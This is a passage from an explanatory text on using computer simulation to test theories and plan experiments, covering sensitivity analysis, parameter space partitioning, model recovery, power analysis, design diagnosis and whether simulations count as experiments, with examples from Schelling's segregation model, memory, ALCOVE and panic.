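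The way households search also affects the scale of the segregation. Schelling moved each unhappy household to the nearest satisfactory house, and under this rule the clusters may grow large but stop before the whole city divides in two. Gauvin and colleagues avoided this by letting households move to any satisfactory house. The starting layout can matter too. *Space Matters* varied where the crowded and empty areas were at the start, and in several cases this changed the map of outcomes as much as changing the settings did.

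Moderate preferences still produce clusters of like households over a wide range of conditions. But the 80% figure, the division of a whole city and the frozen state all depend on details that Schelling's idea about preferences does not specify.

### From one setting to all of them

The map of Schelling's model is easy to draw because it has two settings. A model with twenty needs another approach.

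The method that takes the fewest runs is to start from a baseline and change one setting at a time. Trying a high and a low value of each of twenty settings takes 41 runs, including the baseline, and shows which settings have a strong effect near that baseline. It misses effects that appear only when two settings change together. In the panic model, for example, let the baseline be a person who has drunk no coffee and does not believe that arousal is dangerous. Coffee alone raises arousal to 0.3. The belief alone has almost no effect, because there is no arousal for it to act on. Together they take arousal past 1 and cause a panic attack, but a researcher who changed only one setting at a time would conclude that the belief hardly matters. GMDSI's *Global Sensitivity Analysis (GSA)*, a guide for groundwater modellers, explains that in most models the effect of a setting depends on where one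 measures it, so measurements at a single point are often not enough.

Researchers can instead sample the whole space. A grid with ten values of each setting takes 100,000 runs for five settings and ten billion for ten. Random sampling avoids this explosion, but it can miss a behaviour that occurs in only a small part of the space. If the behaviour occupies a fraction v, the chance that n random runs all miss it is

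(1 − v)ⁿ

If a behaviour occupies a thousandth of the space, 1,000 runs will miss it 37% of the time. This is tolerable when the aim is to describe typical behaviour, but less so when it is to show that the theory rules something out.

Plotting thousands of results against each setting, or calculating a correlation, can lead a researcher to misinterpret them, as Pappenberger, Iorgulescu and Beven (2006) showed in *Sensitivity analysis based on regional splits and regression trees (SARS-RT)*. In Schelling's model with few empty houses, for example, segregation is low when households want few neighbours like themselves, high when they want a moderate number, and low again when they want a great many. The correlation between preference and segregation could be close to zero, even though preference determines whether segregation is low or high.

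Variance-based sensitivity analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed, handles both problems better. It measures how much of the variation in the outcome each setting accounts for. For a setting Xᵢ and an outcome Y, the share is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To measure a setting's influence, we hold it at one value, average the outcome over all the other settings, and see how much that average moves as the setting changes. We take the four combinations of coffee and belief as equally likely and round peak arousal to 0 for neither, 0.3 for coffee alone, 0 for belief alone and 1 for both. The average is 0.65 with coffee and 0 without it, so coffee accounts for about 63% of the variance. The average is 0.5 with the belief and 0.15 without it, so the belief accounts for about 18%. Another 18% comes from the two acting together, an effect that changing one setting at a time had missed.

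A standard way of estimating these shares of variance takes N × (k + 2) runs for k settings, where N is often 1,000 or more, so twenty settings need at least 22,000 runs. The shares also depend on the ranges that the researcher chose. In a sample with no coffee drinkers, the belief would seem not to matter. The shares show which settings deserve attention but not what the model does, because two models with identical shares can make opposite predictions.

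In prior predictive simulation, the researcher chooses a probability distribution for each of the model's settings before seeing any data, to describe how plausible each value is. The program draws a set of values from these distributions, runs the model with them, and records the simulated experimental data. After many repetitions, the recorded data show what results to expect, given the theory and the researcher's uncertainty about its settings.

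In the number game, suppose we assign equal probability to two settings, one in which players toss a coin between 3 and 4 and one in which they choose from 0 to 17. Groups finish within ten rounds 98% of the time in the first setting and 3% of the time in the second, so we should expect about half of all groups to finish by then. If we had given the coin toss a probability of nine in ten, we would expect 88%. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from our judgement about the settings. Both forecasts use the same theory of how people play, so an experiment that found 50% would not favour one theory over another. Researchers who use this method should therefore publish their distributions over the settings and try others.

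### Listing every pattern

Psychologists often want to know only whether people respond faster in one condition than in another, so a theory that predicts the order correctly may still be a good theory even if its exact response times are wrong. Pitt, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Global Model Analysis by Parameter Space Partitioning*, proposed listing every pattern a model can produce and grouping the model's parameter settings by the pattern they produce.

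Their simplest example has three conditions, whose results can come out in 13 orders, counting ties. One imaginary model can produce three of these orders, and most of its parameter values produce the order that people show. Another model can produce nine, and only a small share of its parameter values produce the human order. Both models can match the data, but the match is much more impressive for the model that can produce only three orders.

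To find the patterns, the program starts from any settings that work and makes a small random jump. If the new settings give the same pattern, it moves there and jumps again, gradually covering the region where that pattern occurs. If they give a different pattern, it checks whether that pattern is new and then goes back to the previous settings. It starts another search from the settings that gave each new pattern. In a test with ten settings and 100 hidden patterns, this method found all of them in nine minutes, while random sampling found about 23 in the same time.

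Pitt and colleagues then applied the method to ALCOVE, a model in which people learn categories by comparing each new object with examples they remember. In a classic experiment from 1961, people learned to sort eight objects, which differed in size, colour and shape, into two groups of four. There are six basic ways to divide the objects. People find the division easiest to learn when a single feature decides the group, and harder when they have to combine two. Three other divisions are harder still, and about equally difficult. The hardest is the one that requires all three features, with no simpler rule to help.

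Six difficulties can be ranked in 4,683 orders, counting ties. ALCOVE produced 200 of these orders across 200 searches, but only 17 appeared in every search. The human order was one of the 17, although it occupied only 0.52% of the model's parameter space. The eleven largest regions took up more than 99% of the space, and most of them produced orders that resembled the human one.

These eleven also show what ALCOVE predicts. Two of the intermediate divisions were equally hard in all of them, so an experiment that found a clear difference would count against ALCOVE. But the division by a single feature was easier than the one by two features in only four of the eleven, equally hard in four, and harder in three. People find the single-feature division easier, and ALCOVE can reproduce this result but doesn't predict it. Before 2006, someone who had fitted ALCOVE to the data and seen the right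 order could easily have thought that the model predicted it.

A weakness of the method is that the researcher has to define what counts as a pattern. Pitt and colleagues compared TRACE and Merge, two models of speech recognition that differ in whether knowing a word can affect how a listener perceives its sounds or only the later decision about what the sounds were. They simulated an experiment in which people heard recordings spliced from different words, such as the start of "jog" and the end of "job". The experiment allowed nearly three million patterns of response. TRACE produced 23 of them and Merge 51, and both produced the human pattern. When Pitt and colleagues required a response to be more decisive before counting it, TRACE produced 7 patterns and Merge 26, and Merge no longer produced the human one. Neither theory specifies how decisive a response has to be, yet this choice determined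 whether Merge could account for the data.

The size of a region also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on how the model is written. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and a pattern appears whenever it is below 0.5, so the pattern takes up half the space. If the programmer had used the square of that setting instead, the same pattern would take up a quarter. Pitt and colleagues accept this, and say that sizes are meaningful only if the settings correspond to something psychological. The searches can also be slow. On a computer of the time, they took between 22 minutes and 24 hours for TRACE and Merge, which are small models.

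### Trying to break the model

A search can also look for settings that make a particular conclusion of the model fail, as Miller (1998) proposed in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*. The researcher states the conclusion and the range within which each setting may vary. The program tries a batch of settings, keeps those that weaken the conclusion most, combines and slightly alters them to make the next batch, and repeats. Programmers call this a genetic algorithm because it works like selective breeding.

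Miller tested World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, which simulates the world's population, industry, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes a diagram of the model's parts that would fill a newspaper broadsheet, and says there is no hope of understanding all the interactions at a glance. Random errors in World3's inputs can change its population figures a good deal without changing the general trends, which might reassure its users. Miller searched for the worst combinations of errors and found small but powerful nonlinear effects that may point to weaknesses in the model.

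I think searching for settings that break a prediction is the strongest of these methods for defending it, because it is the only one designed to prove the prediction wrong. Surviving a determined search is better evidence than surviving the same number of random runs. It is still not proof, since the search may have stopped too early or got stuck on a combination that is only moderately damaging. The search also doesn't show how common the damaging settings are, so it works best alongside a broader survey of the settings. Some of the settings it finds may be absurd, such as a birth rate that no population has ever had, so someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the failure matters.

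### Why a theory has to rule something out

A theory that can produce any pattern predicts nothing, even if it matches the data well. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued that psychologists had often overlooked this when they adjusted a theory's free parameters until its output closely matched their data and then treated the match as support.

Roberts and Pashler think a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted. If all 13 orders of three conditions were equally likely, the imaginary model with three patterns would match by luck 23% of the time, the one with nine 69%, and one with all 13 every time. They also want the reader to know how firmly the data exclude the results that the theory forbids. If a theory requires a delay to be under 20 milliseconds, and the measured delay is 10 give or take 30, the theory could hardly have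 failed the test. Finally, the reader needs to know whether anyone thought the forbidden results were likely. A theory of panic might rule out only attacks lasting a month, which nobody expected to see anyway.

Roberts and Pashler (2000) recommend working out how the theory limits the possible results, checking how firmly the actual results fall within those limits, and asking whether plausible alternatives would have fallen outside them. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, applies the same requirement by comparing the prior predictive, which describes the data the theory leads us to expect, with the data that seemed plausible before the experiment. If the two cover the same range of outcomes, the experiment can't test the theory much, and it would be better to find this out before running it.

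Roberts and Pashler also said they knew of no lasting theory whose early support came only from good fits. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied with six supposed examples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that in the three cases from outside psychology it was easy to see what the theory ruled out, so the fit had been a real test. They found various flaws in the three psychological examples. I find their answer about Kepler convincing, because an ellipse has a definite shape and a planet that departed from it would have been hard to explain away.

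Fitting is still useful. A theory that can't match the data at any setting is probably wrong, and fitting is an easy way to discover this. But a match is evidence for the theory only once somebody has shown how the theory could have failed to match.

### The theory or its auxiliary assumptions

A result that still holds after the search over settings may come from something the programmer added. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, discuss how auxiliary assumptions form a "protective belt" around a theory. If people do worse at a game after drinking coffee, we can still believe that coffee makes people alert, because it may also make them jittery or the game may be a poor measure of alertness. A simulation lets researchers find out which assumptions a prediction depends on before they have a failed experiment to explain.

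A reasonable rule is to credit a result to the theory only if it passes two tests. It should survive every defensible change to the auxiliary assumptions, including changes to several at once. It should also disappear when the programmer removes the part of the theory that is supposed to cause it.

A simulated result is more likely to come from the theory itself if it persists when incidental details of the simulation change and disappears when the theory's key assumption is removed. The freezing of hard spheres meets both conditions. It appeared with 32 spheres and with 108, and in two different methods of calculation. If the spheres could pass through each other, they would behave as an ideal gas, which does not freeze at any density. The clustering in Schelling's model also meets both conditions fairly well. It persists when the size of the neighbourhood changes and over a wide range of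 numbers of empty houses, and if nobody cares who their neighbours are, nobody has a reason to move.

The helping in the tag model fails the first test because it depended on how the program treated identical tags. The ending of attacks in the panic model also fails because it depended on the added bodily feedback, so it should not be credited to the loop between arousal and threat.

Many simulation results hold under some auxiliary assumptions but not others, and should be reported as conditionals. The preferences in Schelling's segregation model imply a city divided on a large scale if households search widely for a new home, but may imply only scattered clusters if households take the nearest home that suits them. Researchers could make the prediction firmer by surveying how people actually search.

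It is hard to decide which changes to the assumptions are defensible. Nobody can try every change, and researchers who like a result may not think very hard about the assumptions that would remove it, so it helps to ask someone who doubts the theory to choose the alternatives. Testing them also takes more work than people expect. For Bavelas's game, a theory that fits in one sentence led to 90 programs.

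## Using simulated data to plan the experiment

Even if two theories make different predictions, an experiment may fail to tell them apart. The difference may be small compared with the variation between people, or the experiment may use a condition in which the theories agree. Researchers can check for this by simulating the experiment first. They generate data from each theory, add the noise they expect in real measurements, and run their planned analysis. Since they know which theory produced each set of data, they can count how often the analysis identifies the correct one.

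### When to test a memory

People forget new information quickly at first and then more slowly. Two simple theories give different formulas for the chance p of recalling a word after x seconds:

power law: p = a(x + 1)⁻ᵇ

exponential: p = a × e⁻ᵇˣ

Here a is the chance of recalling the word immediately and b sets the speed of forgetting. Suppose that everyone recalls every word immediately, so a is 1, and that a first test finds 50% recall after 10 seconds. Both theories can match this result, the power law with b = 0.289 and the exponential with b = 0.069. They then predict:

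| Delay | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 67% | 81% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 55 seconds | 31% | 2% |
| 200 seconds | 22% | 0% |

Testing more people at 10 seconds would not help at all. The gap is widest at about 55 seconds.

Suppose the researchers test 20 words at one more delay and choose the theory that makes the number recalled more probable. If they simulated this experiment many times, they would get a table like the one below, called a confusion matrix.

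| Delay and true theory | Analysis chooses power law | Analysis chooses exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, power law | 69% | 31% |
| 3 seconds, exponential | 16% | 84% |
| 55 seconds, power law | 97% | 3% |
| 55 seconds, exponential | 1% | 99% |

The first test might have measured recall slightly inaccurately. If true recall at 10 seconds is anywhere from 40% to 60%, the power law predicts 21% to 42% at 55 seconds and the exponential predicts 1% to 6%, so a test at 55 seconds can still distinguish them. At 3 seconds, the two predicted ranges almost touch.

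The best experimental condition is harder to find when the theories have more settings to estimate, because a theory that seems to predict something different from its rival may match it after a small adjustment. For a fairer comparison, researchers generate data from one theory, fit the other theory to those data as closely as possible, and measure the remaining mismatch. They do this in both directions over the plausible settings and choose the condition that leaves the largest mismatch.

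They can also choose each condition after seeing the results so far, as in the example above. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2011), in *Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation*, used this method to choose delays that would separate the power law from the exponential, and report that it succeeded in a comparison with two non-adaptive methods. The choice of delay depends on the researchers' starting assumptions about the settings, which could be wrong. For the related task of estimating one person's rate of forgetting, *Knowing what to know* found that adaptive choice still did better than other sequential methods when these assumptions were misleading.

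### Recovering the right answer

In the forgetting example, the first test fixed the speed of forgetting. More often, researchers have to estimate a theory's settings from the same data they use to test it. Parameter recovery checks whether they can. They choose values for the settings, simulate data, fit the model to them, and compare the estimates with the values they chose.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, demonstrate this with a game in which a player makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, but the player doesn't know this. In one of their models, the player keeps an estimated value Q for each machine and updates it after each play:

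new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is the learning rate. Two wins in a row raise Q from 0 to 0.19 if α is 0.1, and to 0.75 if α is 0.5. Another setting, β, controls how consistently the player chooses the machine with the higher value. If β is zero, the player chooses at random.

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players with different settings. They could recover β well when it was between 1 and 10, but outside that range their estimates of both β and the learning rate were worse. Players with very low β choose almost at random, so their choices show little about what they have learned, and players with very high β all behave in nearly the same way. If real participants have β values outside this range, researchers may not be able to measure how fast they learn.

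A model that leaves out a factor the researchers aren't studying can also give poor estimates. Wilson and Collins simulated players who slightly preferred the machine on the left. When they fitted a model that ignored this preference, they recovered both settings poorly. Adding the preference to the model greatly improved the estimates.

Researchers often summarise parameter recovery as a correlation between the true and estimated values. For example, *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports a correlation of 0.948 for its learning rate over 200 simulated data sets. A high correlation is reassuring but can hide a bias, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true value. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend plotting the estimates against the true values as well.

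Model recovery asks whether the analysis can identify which model produced the data. Wilson and Collins simulated players from five models and fitted all five to each player's choices. In the simplest model, the player presses buttons at random, perhaps with a preference for one of them. In the most complex, the player learns the machines' values and also tends to repeat earlier choices. They chose the model with the lowest score on the Bayesian information criterion:

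BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln(T)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits, k is the number of settings and T is the number of choices. Without the second term, the model with the most settings would almost always score best. With 1,000 choices, each extra setting adds 6.9 to the score.

When the simulated players were noisy, the analysis always identified data from the random model correctly, but it identified data from the most complex model only 30% of the time. Even so, the analysis is more trustworthy when it chooses the most complex model, because the random model often fits noisy data from the other models best too. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, there is a 97% chance that the most complex model produced the data when it fits best, compared with 54% for the random model. With less noise, the models were much easier to tell apart.

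A simple experiment can make this problem worse. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* simulated studies of how animals and people learn that one event predicts another. With simple designs chosen by hand, the analysis often attributed data from complex models to simpler ones, and sometimes did worse than chance. Both kinds of model fitted the data about equally well, so the penalty for extra settings decided the result. Computer-optimised designs separated the models better but were more complicated.

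It is sensible to test recovery on hard cases. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, a study of brain responses to unexpected sounds, used settings chosen because the rival models made very similar predictions there. An analysis that can separate the models at those settings should do at least as well at most others.

Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery is a best case, because one of the models produced the simulated data, while the process in a real person's mind is probably more complicated than any of them.

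### How many people to test

The number of participants an experiment needs depends on how far apart the theories' predictions are and how much the measurements vary. Suppose two theories try to explain why people who fear their own arousal are more likely to panic after drinking coffee. The feedback theory says that fear amplifies the effect of the coffee, and predicts that their heart rate will rise by 6 beats a minute more than other people's. The sensitivity theory says that they merely react a little more strongly to caffeine, and predicts a difference of 2. The rise varies between people with a standard deviation of 12. (These numbers are invented.)

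The researchers want to reject the sensitivity theory if the feedback theory is true. They accept a 5% risk of rejecting it wrongly, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of rejecting it when they should. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × 12² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (6 − 2)² ≈ 112

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 112 people in each group, the researchers would reject the sensitivity theory if the measured difference were more than about 4.6 beats a minute.

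To check this by simulation, the researchers would draw 112 heart-rate rises for each group under the feedback theory, run the test, and repeat this thousands of times. About 80% of the simulated experiments should reject the sensitivity theory. The formula is quicker in a case this simple, but they can easily change the simulation to include people who drop out, faulty heart monitors or a few participants with extreme reactions.

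If the noise is twice as large, with a standard deviation of 24, they need 446 people in each group, about four times as many. If they still test only 112, power falls from 80% to 35%. *Asymptotic Properties of a Neyman-Pearson Test* gives the general formula for comparing two models with normally distributed noise, in which power depends on the squared difference between their predictions divided by the variance of the noise. Halving the noise, perhaps by testing each person several times, therefore reduces the number of people needed by as much as doubling the difference between the predictions would.

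An ordinary power calculation gives the number of people needed to detect any difference between the groups, which is about 63 per group if the feedback theory is true. But both theories predict a difference, so detecting a difference doesn't decide between them. With 63 people in each group, the researchers would have only a 59% chance of rejecting the sensitivity theory if the feedback theory is true.

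A small study can also mislead when it does find a difference. Suppose the sensitivity theory is true, so the real difference is 2 beats a minute, and the researchers test 25 people in each group for any difference. They will get a statistically significant result only about 9% of the time. To be significant, the measured difference has to be at least 6.7 beats a minute, and the significant results average about 8, four times the true value. About 6% of them have the wrong sign, suggesting that people who fear arousal react less to coffee.

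In 2014 Andrew Gelman and John Carlin recommended that study plans include estimates of the risk of both errors, which they called errors of magnitude and sign. In this example, the error of magnitude is especially harmful because a published difference of 8 would look like support for the feedback theory, which predicts 6. Gelman and Carlin advise basing the calculation on an effect size that is plausible given outside evidence. Using the effect from a small study that happened to reach significance would carry that study's exaggeration into the next plan.

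### Simulating the whole study

An experiment can have enough participants and still answer the wrong question. Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs*, ask researchers to write the whole study as a program with four parts:

- The model describes how the world might work, including the size of any effects and the noise.
- The inquiry is the question, such as how much more coffee raises the heart rate of people who fear arousal.
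- The data strategy covers whom to study, how to assign them to conditions and what to measure.
- The answer strategy is the statistical analysis.

Writing down these four parts is called declaring the design. To diagnose it, the researchers run the program many times and compare the answers from the analysis with the true answer under the model. They can then calculate the power, the bias (how far the average answer is from the truth), and how often the confidence intervals contain the true value. Blair and colleagues provide software for this called DeclareDesign.

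They also reviewed the existing tools for planning studies, most of which were power calculators. They tested the tools on an experiment in which the chance of receiving a treatment varied between blocks of participants. None of the tools could properly account for this variation, and none calculated bias. In their own simulation, a researcher who looked only at power would have chosen the wrong method of analysis. That method had more power than the others only because it underestimated the uncertainty in its estimates, so its confidence intervals missed the true value too often.

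In another of their examples, researchers want to know the effect of one treatment on people who do not receive a second. They can divide participants into three groups (no treatment, the first treatment and the second) or add a fourth that receives both. The four-group design is more precise because it compares half of the participants with the other half, whereas the three-group design compares a third with a third. But if the treatments interact and the analysis ignores this, the four-group estimate is biased. If receiving both adds 0.2 to the outcome beyond the sum of their separate effects, the estimate is 0.1 too high. The four-group design is therefore better when the interaction is weak, and the three-group design when it is strong. People often choose four groups because they expect an interaction, which makes sense if they want to measure it but not if they want the effect of one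 treatment alone.

The method also works for some historical research. Suppose a historian wants to know whether a strong middle class caused a particular revolution, and can look for one of two clues. The common clue turns up 75% of the time if the explanation is true and 25% of the time if it is false. The rare clue turns up 30% of the time if the explanation is true and 5% if it is false. Finding the rare clue is stronger evidence, but Blair and colleagues found that a researcher who relies on the common one draws better conclusions on average. If the explanation is equally likely to be true or false at the start, and the historian always chooses the more likely answer, the historian is right 75% of the time with the common clue and 62.5% with the rare one, because the rare clue is usually absent even when the explanation is true.

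This kind of diagnosis depends on the model the researchers assume. Blair and colleagues accept that this seems circular, since the purpose of the study is to learn about the model. They reply that anyone who calculates power already has to assume an effect size, and that researchers can repeat the diagnosis under other models to see whether the design still works.

Bayesian statisticians make similar checks with fake data before they analyse real data. A Bayesian analysis takes a starting distribution for each setting, as in prior predictive simulation, and uses the data to update it. To check the analysis, the statistician draws a value from the starting distribution, simulates data with it, and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated to have a 50% chance of containing the true value should contain it half the time. If they contain it only 30%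 of the time, the program contains an error or its approximations understate the uncertainty.

Statisticians also simulate after fitting real data, to see whether the fitted model behaves like the participants. Wilson and Collins describe a game in which the better choice becomes the worse one partway through. A model that just repeats earlier choices can fit the data better than one that responds to wins and losses. But when it generates its own choices, it never learns to switch, so it can't be a good explanation of players who do.

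### Deciding whether to run it

If the analysis usually identifies the right theory, and still does so under other plausible settings and levels of noise, the researchers can run the experiment. The conventional target is 80% power, but they might want more if the experiment will be hard to repeat.

If the analysis often fails, researchers should first try to redesign the experiment. Moving the memory test from 3 seconds to 55 is easy and makes a mistake far less likely. *Research Design in the Social Sciences* (Blair, Coppock and Humphreys, 2023) makes redesign the step after declaration and diagnosis.

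Sometimes the problem is that the theory allows too many results. If the sensitivity theory allowed any difference up to 5 beats a minute, instead of predicting 2, the smallest gap between the theories would be 1, and the researchers would need 1,781 people in each group. It would probably be cheaper to measure how sensitive people are to caffeine and make the theory more specific.

If none of this works, they should not run the experiment. With a standard deviation of 24 and only 50 people available per group, they would have about a 21% chance of rejecting the sensitivity theory when the feedback theory was true. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends simulating even computer-optimised designs. If the simulation can't recover the models, the paper advises revising them, because a real experiment would probably produce uninformative data and waste resources.

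### Writing down the predictions

Before collecting data, the researchers should record what each theory predicts, how they will analyse the data, and which result would count against each theory. Otherwise they could measure a difference of 4 beats a minute and decide afterwards that the feedback theory had predicted it. They could also try several analyses and report only the one that favoured the theory they liked. A dated public record makes both easier to detect. OpenAI has also preregistered forecasts of how an AI model will behave.

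In *Better pre-analysis plans through design declaration and diagnosis*, Blair and colleagues explain that pre-analysis plans show readers which choices the researchers made before they saw the outcomes and which they made afterwards. A plan written as a program is clearer than one written in prose, for the same reason that a theory written as a program is clearer. Readers can also compare the planned code with the final code and see every change.

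Researchers should state in the plan when they will stop collecting data. If they test for a difference at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they find one, their risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. They can keep the overall risk at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each point, and can check this by simulating the whole procedure.

A written plan can leave room for exploration. Blair and colleagues simulated researchers who searched half of their data for unexpected patterns and then tested what they found on the other half. The results were less biased than those of researchers who searched and tested on the same data. But splitting the data made researchers somewhat less likely to find anything, because they had less data for each step.

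### Machines that plan experiments

Some laboratories have automated parts of this process. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam kept a list of competing hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King reports that Adam's method of choosing experiments was competitive with human choices and much more efficient than choosing at random or always picking the cheapest experiment.

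A more recent system, BATCHIE, chooses which drug combinations to test in order to predict how cells respond to all of them. In a 2025 study of 206 drugs and 16 types of cell, it made useful predictions with data from about 4% of the possible experiments.

King expects future AI scientists to use simulation at every stage. They would turn each hypothesis into a program, simulate the results of possible experiments, and choose the experiment most likely to distinguish between the hypotheses, taking its cost and risks into account. Finding the cheapest sequence of experiments is generally too hard to compute, so they would have to approximate it. After each experiment, they would compare the real result with the simulated ones and revise the hypotheses.

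He also warns that simulation cannot reveal phenomena the model leaves out. If the model omits an important process, a program may still fit the data by giving the other settings misleading values. He therefore wants AI scientists to keep several models and to look for new explanations when results differ from all of them in a consistent way.

In the memory experiment, a missing process could go unnoticed. Suppose that people silently rehearse the words, so that recall levels off at 45% and both theories are wrong. At 55 seconds, a typical person would recall nine of the 20 words. This result favours the power law over the exponential by hundreds of millions to one. If the power law were true, a person would recall nine or more words about one time in seven, so nothing would look wrong. A test after 10 minutes would probably expose the mistake, because the power law predicts only 16% recall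 by then. But a program designed to separate the two theories would select 55 seconds over 10 minutes, because their predictions are further apart at the shorter delay. Researchers can reduce this risk by reserving some trials for conditions that the program did not choose, although this leaves fewer trials for deciding between the two theories.

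## Where the comparison with a laboratory experiment fails

Real participants in a memory experiment may silently rehearse the words whether or not the researchers have thought of it, whereas simulated participants rehearse only if somebody has programmed them to. This seems to separate simulations from experiments, but scientists often call their simulations "computer experiments", and several philosophers have argued that simulations are literally experiments. If these philosophers are right, a theory that has passed a simulated test has already passed an experiment of some kind.

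In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2017) argues that they are not, but explains why the idea is tempting. In his example, a cosmologist starts a program with matter spread almost evenly through the early universe and follows it until galaxies form. The result doesn't match the real universe, so she changes the starting distribution and runs the program again. Like an experimenter, she changes something to see what happens, and the outcome can surprise her. Researchers who run simulations also tend to analyse their output with the same statistics and images as experimenters, and to look for errors in similar ways.

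The identity thesis is the claim that simulations literally are experiments. Some philosophers also hold that a simulation can justify a belief about the world because it is an experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the epistemological dependence thesis. This second claim matters more in practice, since a simulation might involve a trivial experiment that gives nobody a reason to trust the simulation.

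### An experiment on what?

Norton and Suppe, writing about atmospheric models in 2001, put the identity thesis bluntly: "Simulation modeling is just another form of experimentation." They hold that a good simulation requires a strict formal match between a basic model, the real system and the computer that runs the program, and that when the match holds, scientists can use the program as an instrument for detecting things about the atmosphere.

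Few real simulations meet this standard. *Simulated Experiments* (Winsberg 2003) describes programs that simulate a shock wave hitting a bubble of gas. The equations ignore viscosity (the gas's internal friction) and the conduction of heat. Some important effects at the shock front are too small and too quick for even the finest grid, so the programmers add assumptions that directly contradict the theory of gases. The results may still be good, and the programmers have learned by long trial and error which ones to trust, but the program does not match the gas in the way Norton and Suppe require.

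Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, avoids this difficulty by treating the programmed computer as the object of the experiment. An experiment requires someone to intervene on a system and observe what it does. A person running a simulation does both with a computer, so Parker calls simulation studies material experiments "in a straightforward sense". This holds even if the computer doesn't match the atmosphere. Whether the result applies to the atmosphere is a separate question, just as a biologist who experiments on a mouse must still ask whether the result applies to people. Parker thinks anyone who ignores the computer will misunderstand simulation, because hardware can fail and researchers may have to alter their programs when they change computers.

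Beisbart replies that researchers don't usually observe the computer in the relevant sense. Suppose a simulation prints the number 1.2, which stands for the surface temperature of a star in some unit. The researcher learns something about the simulated star but nothing about the voltages in the processor, which most researchers could not work out. If she sends the job to a shared network, she may not even know which machine ran it. One could answer that the printout is part of the machine, so reading it counts as observing the machine, and Beisbart admits that "observe" and "experiment" have unclear boundaries.

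His better argument holds wherever we draw the boundary of the machine. Suppose a woman could do all of the program's arithmetic in her head within milliseconds, and made mistakes as often as the computer does. We could use her answers for the same purposes as the computer's, and nobody would say that we had experimented on her brain. So even if Parker is right that a simulation includes an experiment on a computer, that isn't why we believe the result. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009) reach a similar conclusion, basing their explanation on what the computer's states stand for and denying that a simulation needs a physical machine to represent or predict anything. Hardware faults are a real worry, but that doesn't make a simulation an experiment, since they are also a worry for someone who stores photographs on a computer.

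Margaret Morrison compares simulation with measurement. Scientists often need a model to turn an instrument's signals into a result, sometimes with a great deal of computing. A magnetic resonance scanner, for example, picks up signals from protons in the body and computes an image from them. If the image counts as a measurement, it may seem arbitrary to exclude a simulation that starts from real data.

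Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, distinguishes measurements from other calculated results by what the result describes. If we weigh a piece of metal, measure its volume and divide its mass by its volume, we have measured its density, because the result describes the same piece of metal at the same time. If we measure today's temperature and humidity and calculate tomorrow's, we have made a forecast. The scanner's image counts as a measurement because the tissue it shows caused the signals, whereas tomorrow's weather did not cause today's readings. This distinction seems right, and it means that most simulations are not measurements, however much real data they start from.

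### Made of the same stuff

Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch say that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, while someone running a simulation works with a model of it. Their critics point out that experimenters often study one thing to learn about another, as Gregor Mendel did when he grew peas to understand heredity in general.

Isabelle Peschard defends the distinction between experiment and simulation by separating an experiment's target, which is what it is about, from its motivation, which is the reason for doing it. When a biologist experiments on the worm *C. elegans* to understand how genes work in other animals, the worm is the target and the wider interest is the motivation. In a simulation of a storm, the computer is never the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute is largely about words, since one could call the computer the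 target and the storm the motivation. The difference still matters in practice. The biologist learns something about worms even if they turn out to be a poor guide to other animals, but a simulation that is wrong about storms yields only a fact about a program, which is rarely of interest.

Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan give a different reason for preferring experiments. They think an experiment shares its material, and so its causes, with the thing the experimenter wants to understand, while a simulation resembles that thing only in form. The participants in a laboratory market are human beings like those in real markets, or in Morgan's phrase "made of the same stuff as the real world". Whatever makes people overpay outside the laboratory may also make them overpay inside it, even if no economist has identified the cause.

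Shared material isn't enough to make something an experiment, however. An engineer may simulate a silicon device on a computer whose processor is also silicon. Some of the same physical causes operate in the device and the processor, but the engineer is still running a simulation.

Whether an experiment shares material with its target also doesn't determine how much it can teach. In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, the philosopher Emily Parke (2014) discusses twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's group founded from a single cell in 1988 and left to evolve in identical flasks. Biologists have used these populations to suggest how high mutation rates arise in disease-causing strains of *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, and why the fossil record contains long periods of little change broken by short bursts. In one population, average cell size was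 stable for 300 generations, rose by over 25% in the next 100, and then stayed level for another 300.

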